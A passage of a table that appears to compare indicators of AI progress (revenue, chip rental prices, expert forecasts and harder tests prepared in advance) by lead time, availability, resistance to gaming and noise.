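| Revenue | Usually none | Partly | Hard | High, because market shares shift |
| Chip rental prices | Little or none | Yes | Hard | High, because shortages also raise prices |
| Expert forecasts | Little without inside information | Yes | Hard | High; several forecasters expected too little in 2026 |
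| Harder tests built in advance | None before access, but months saved afterwards | Yes, once testers have the model | Hard while the tasks stay private | Low if older models also earn partial credit |
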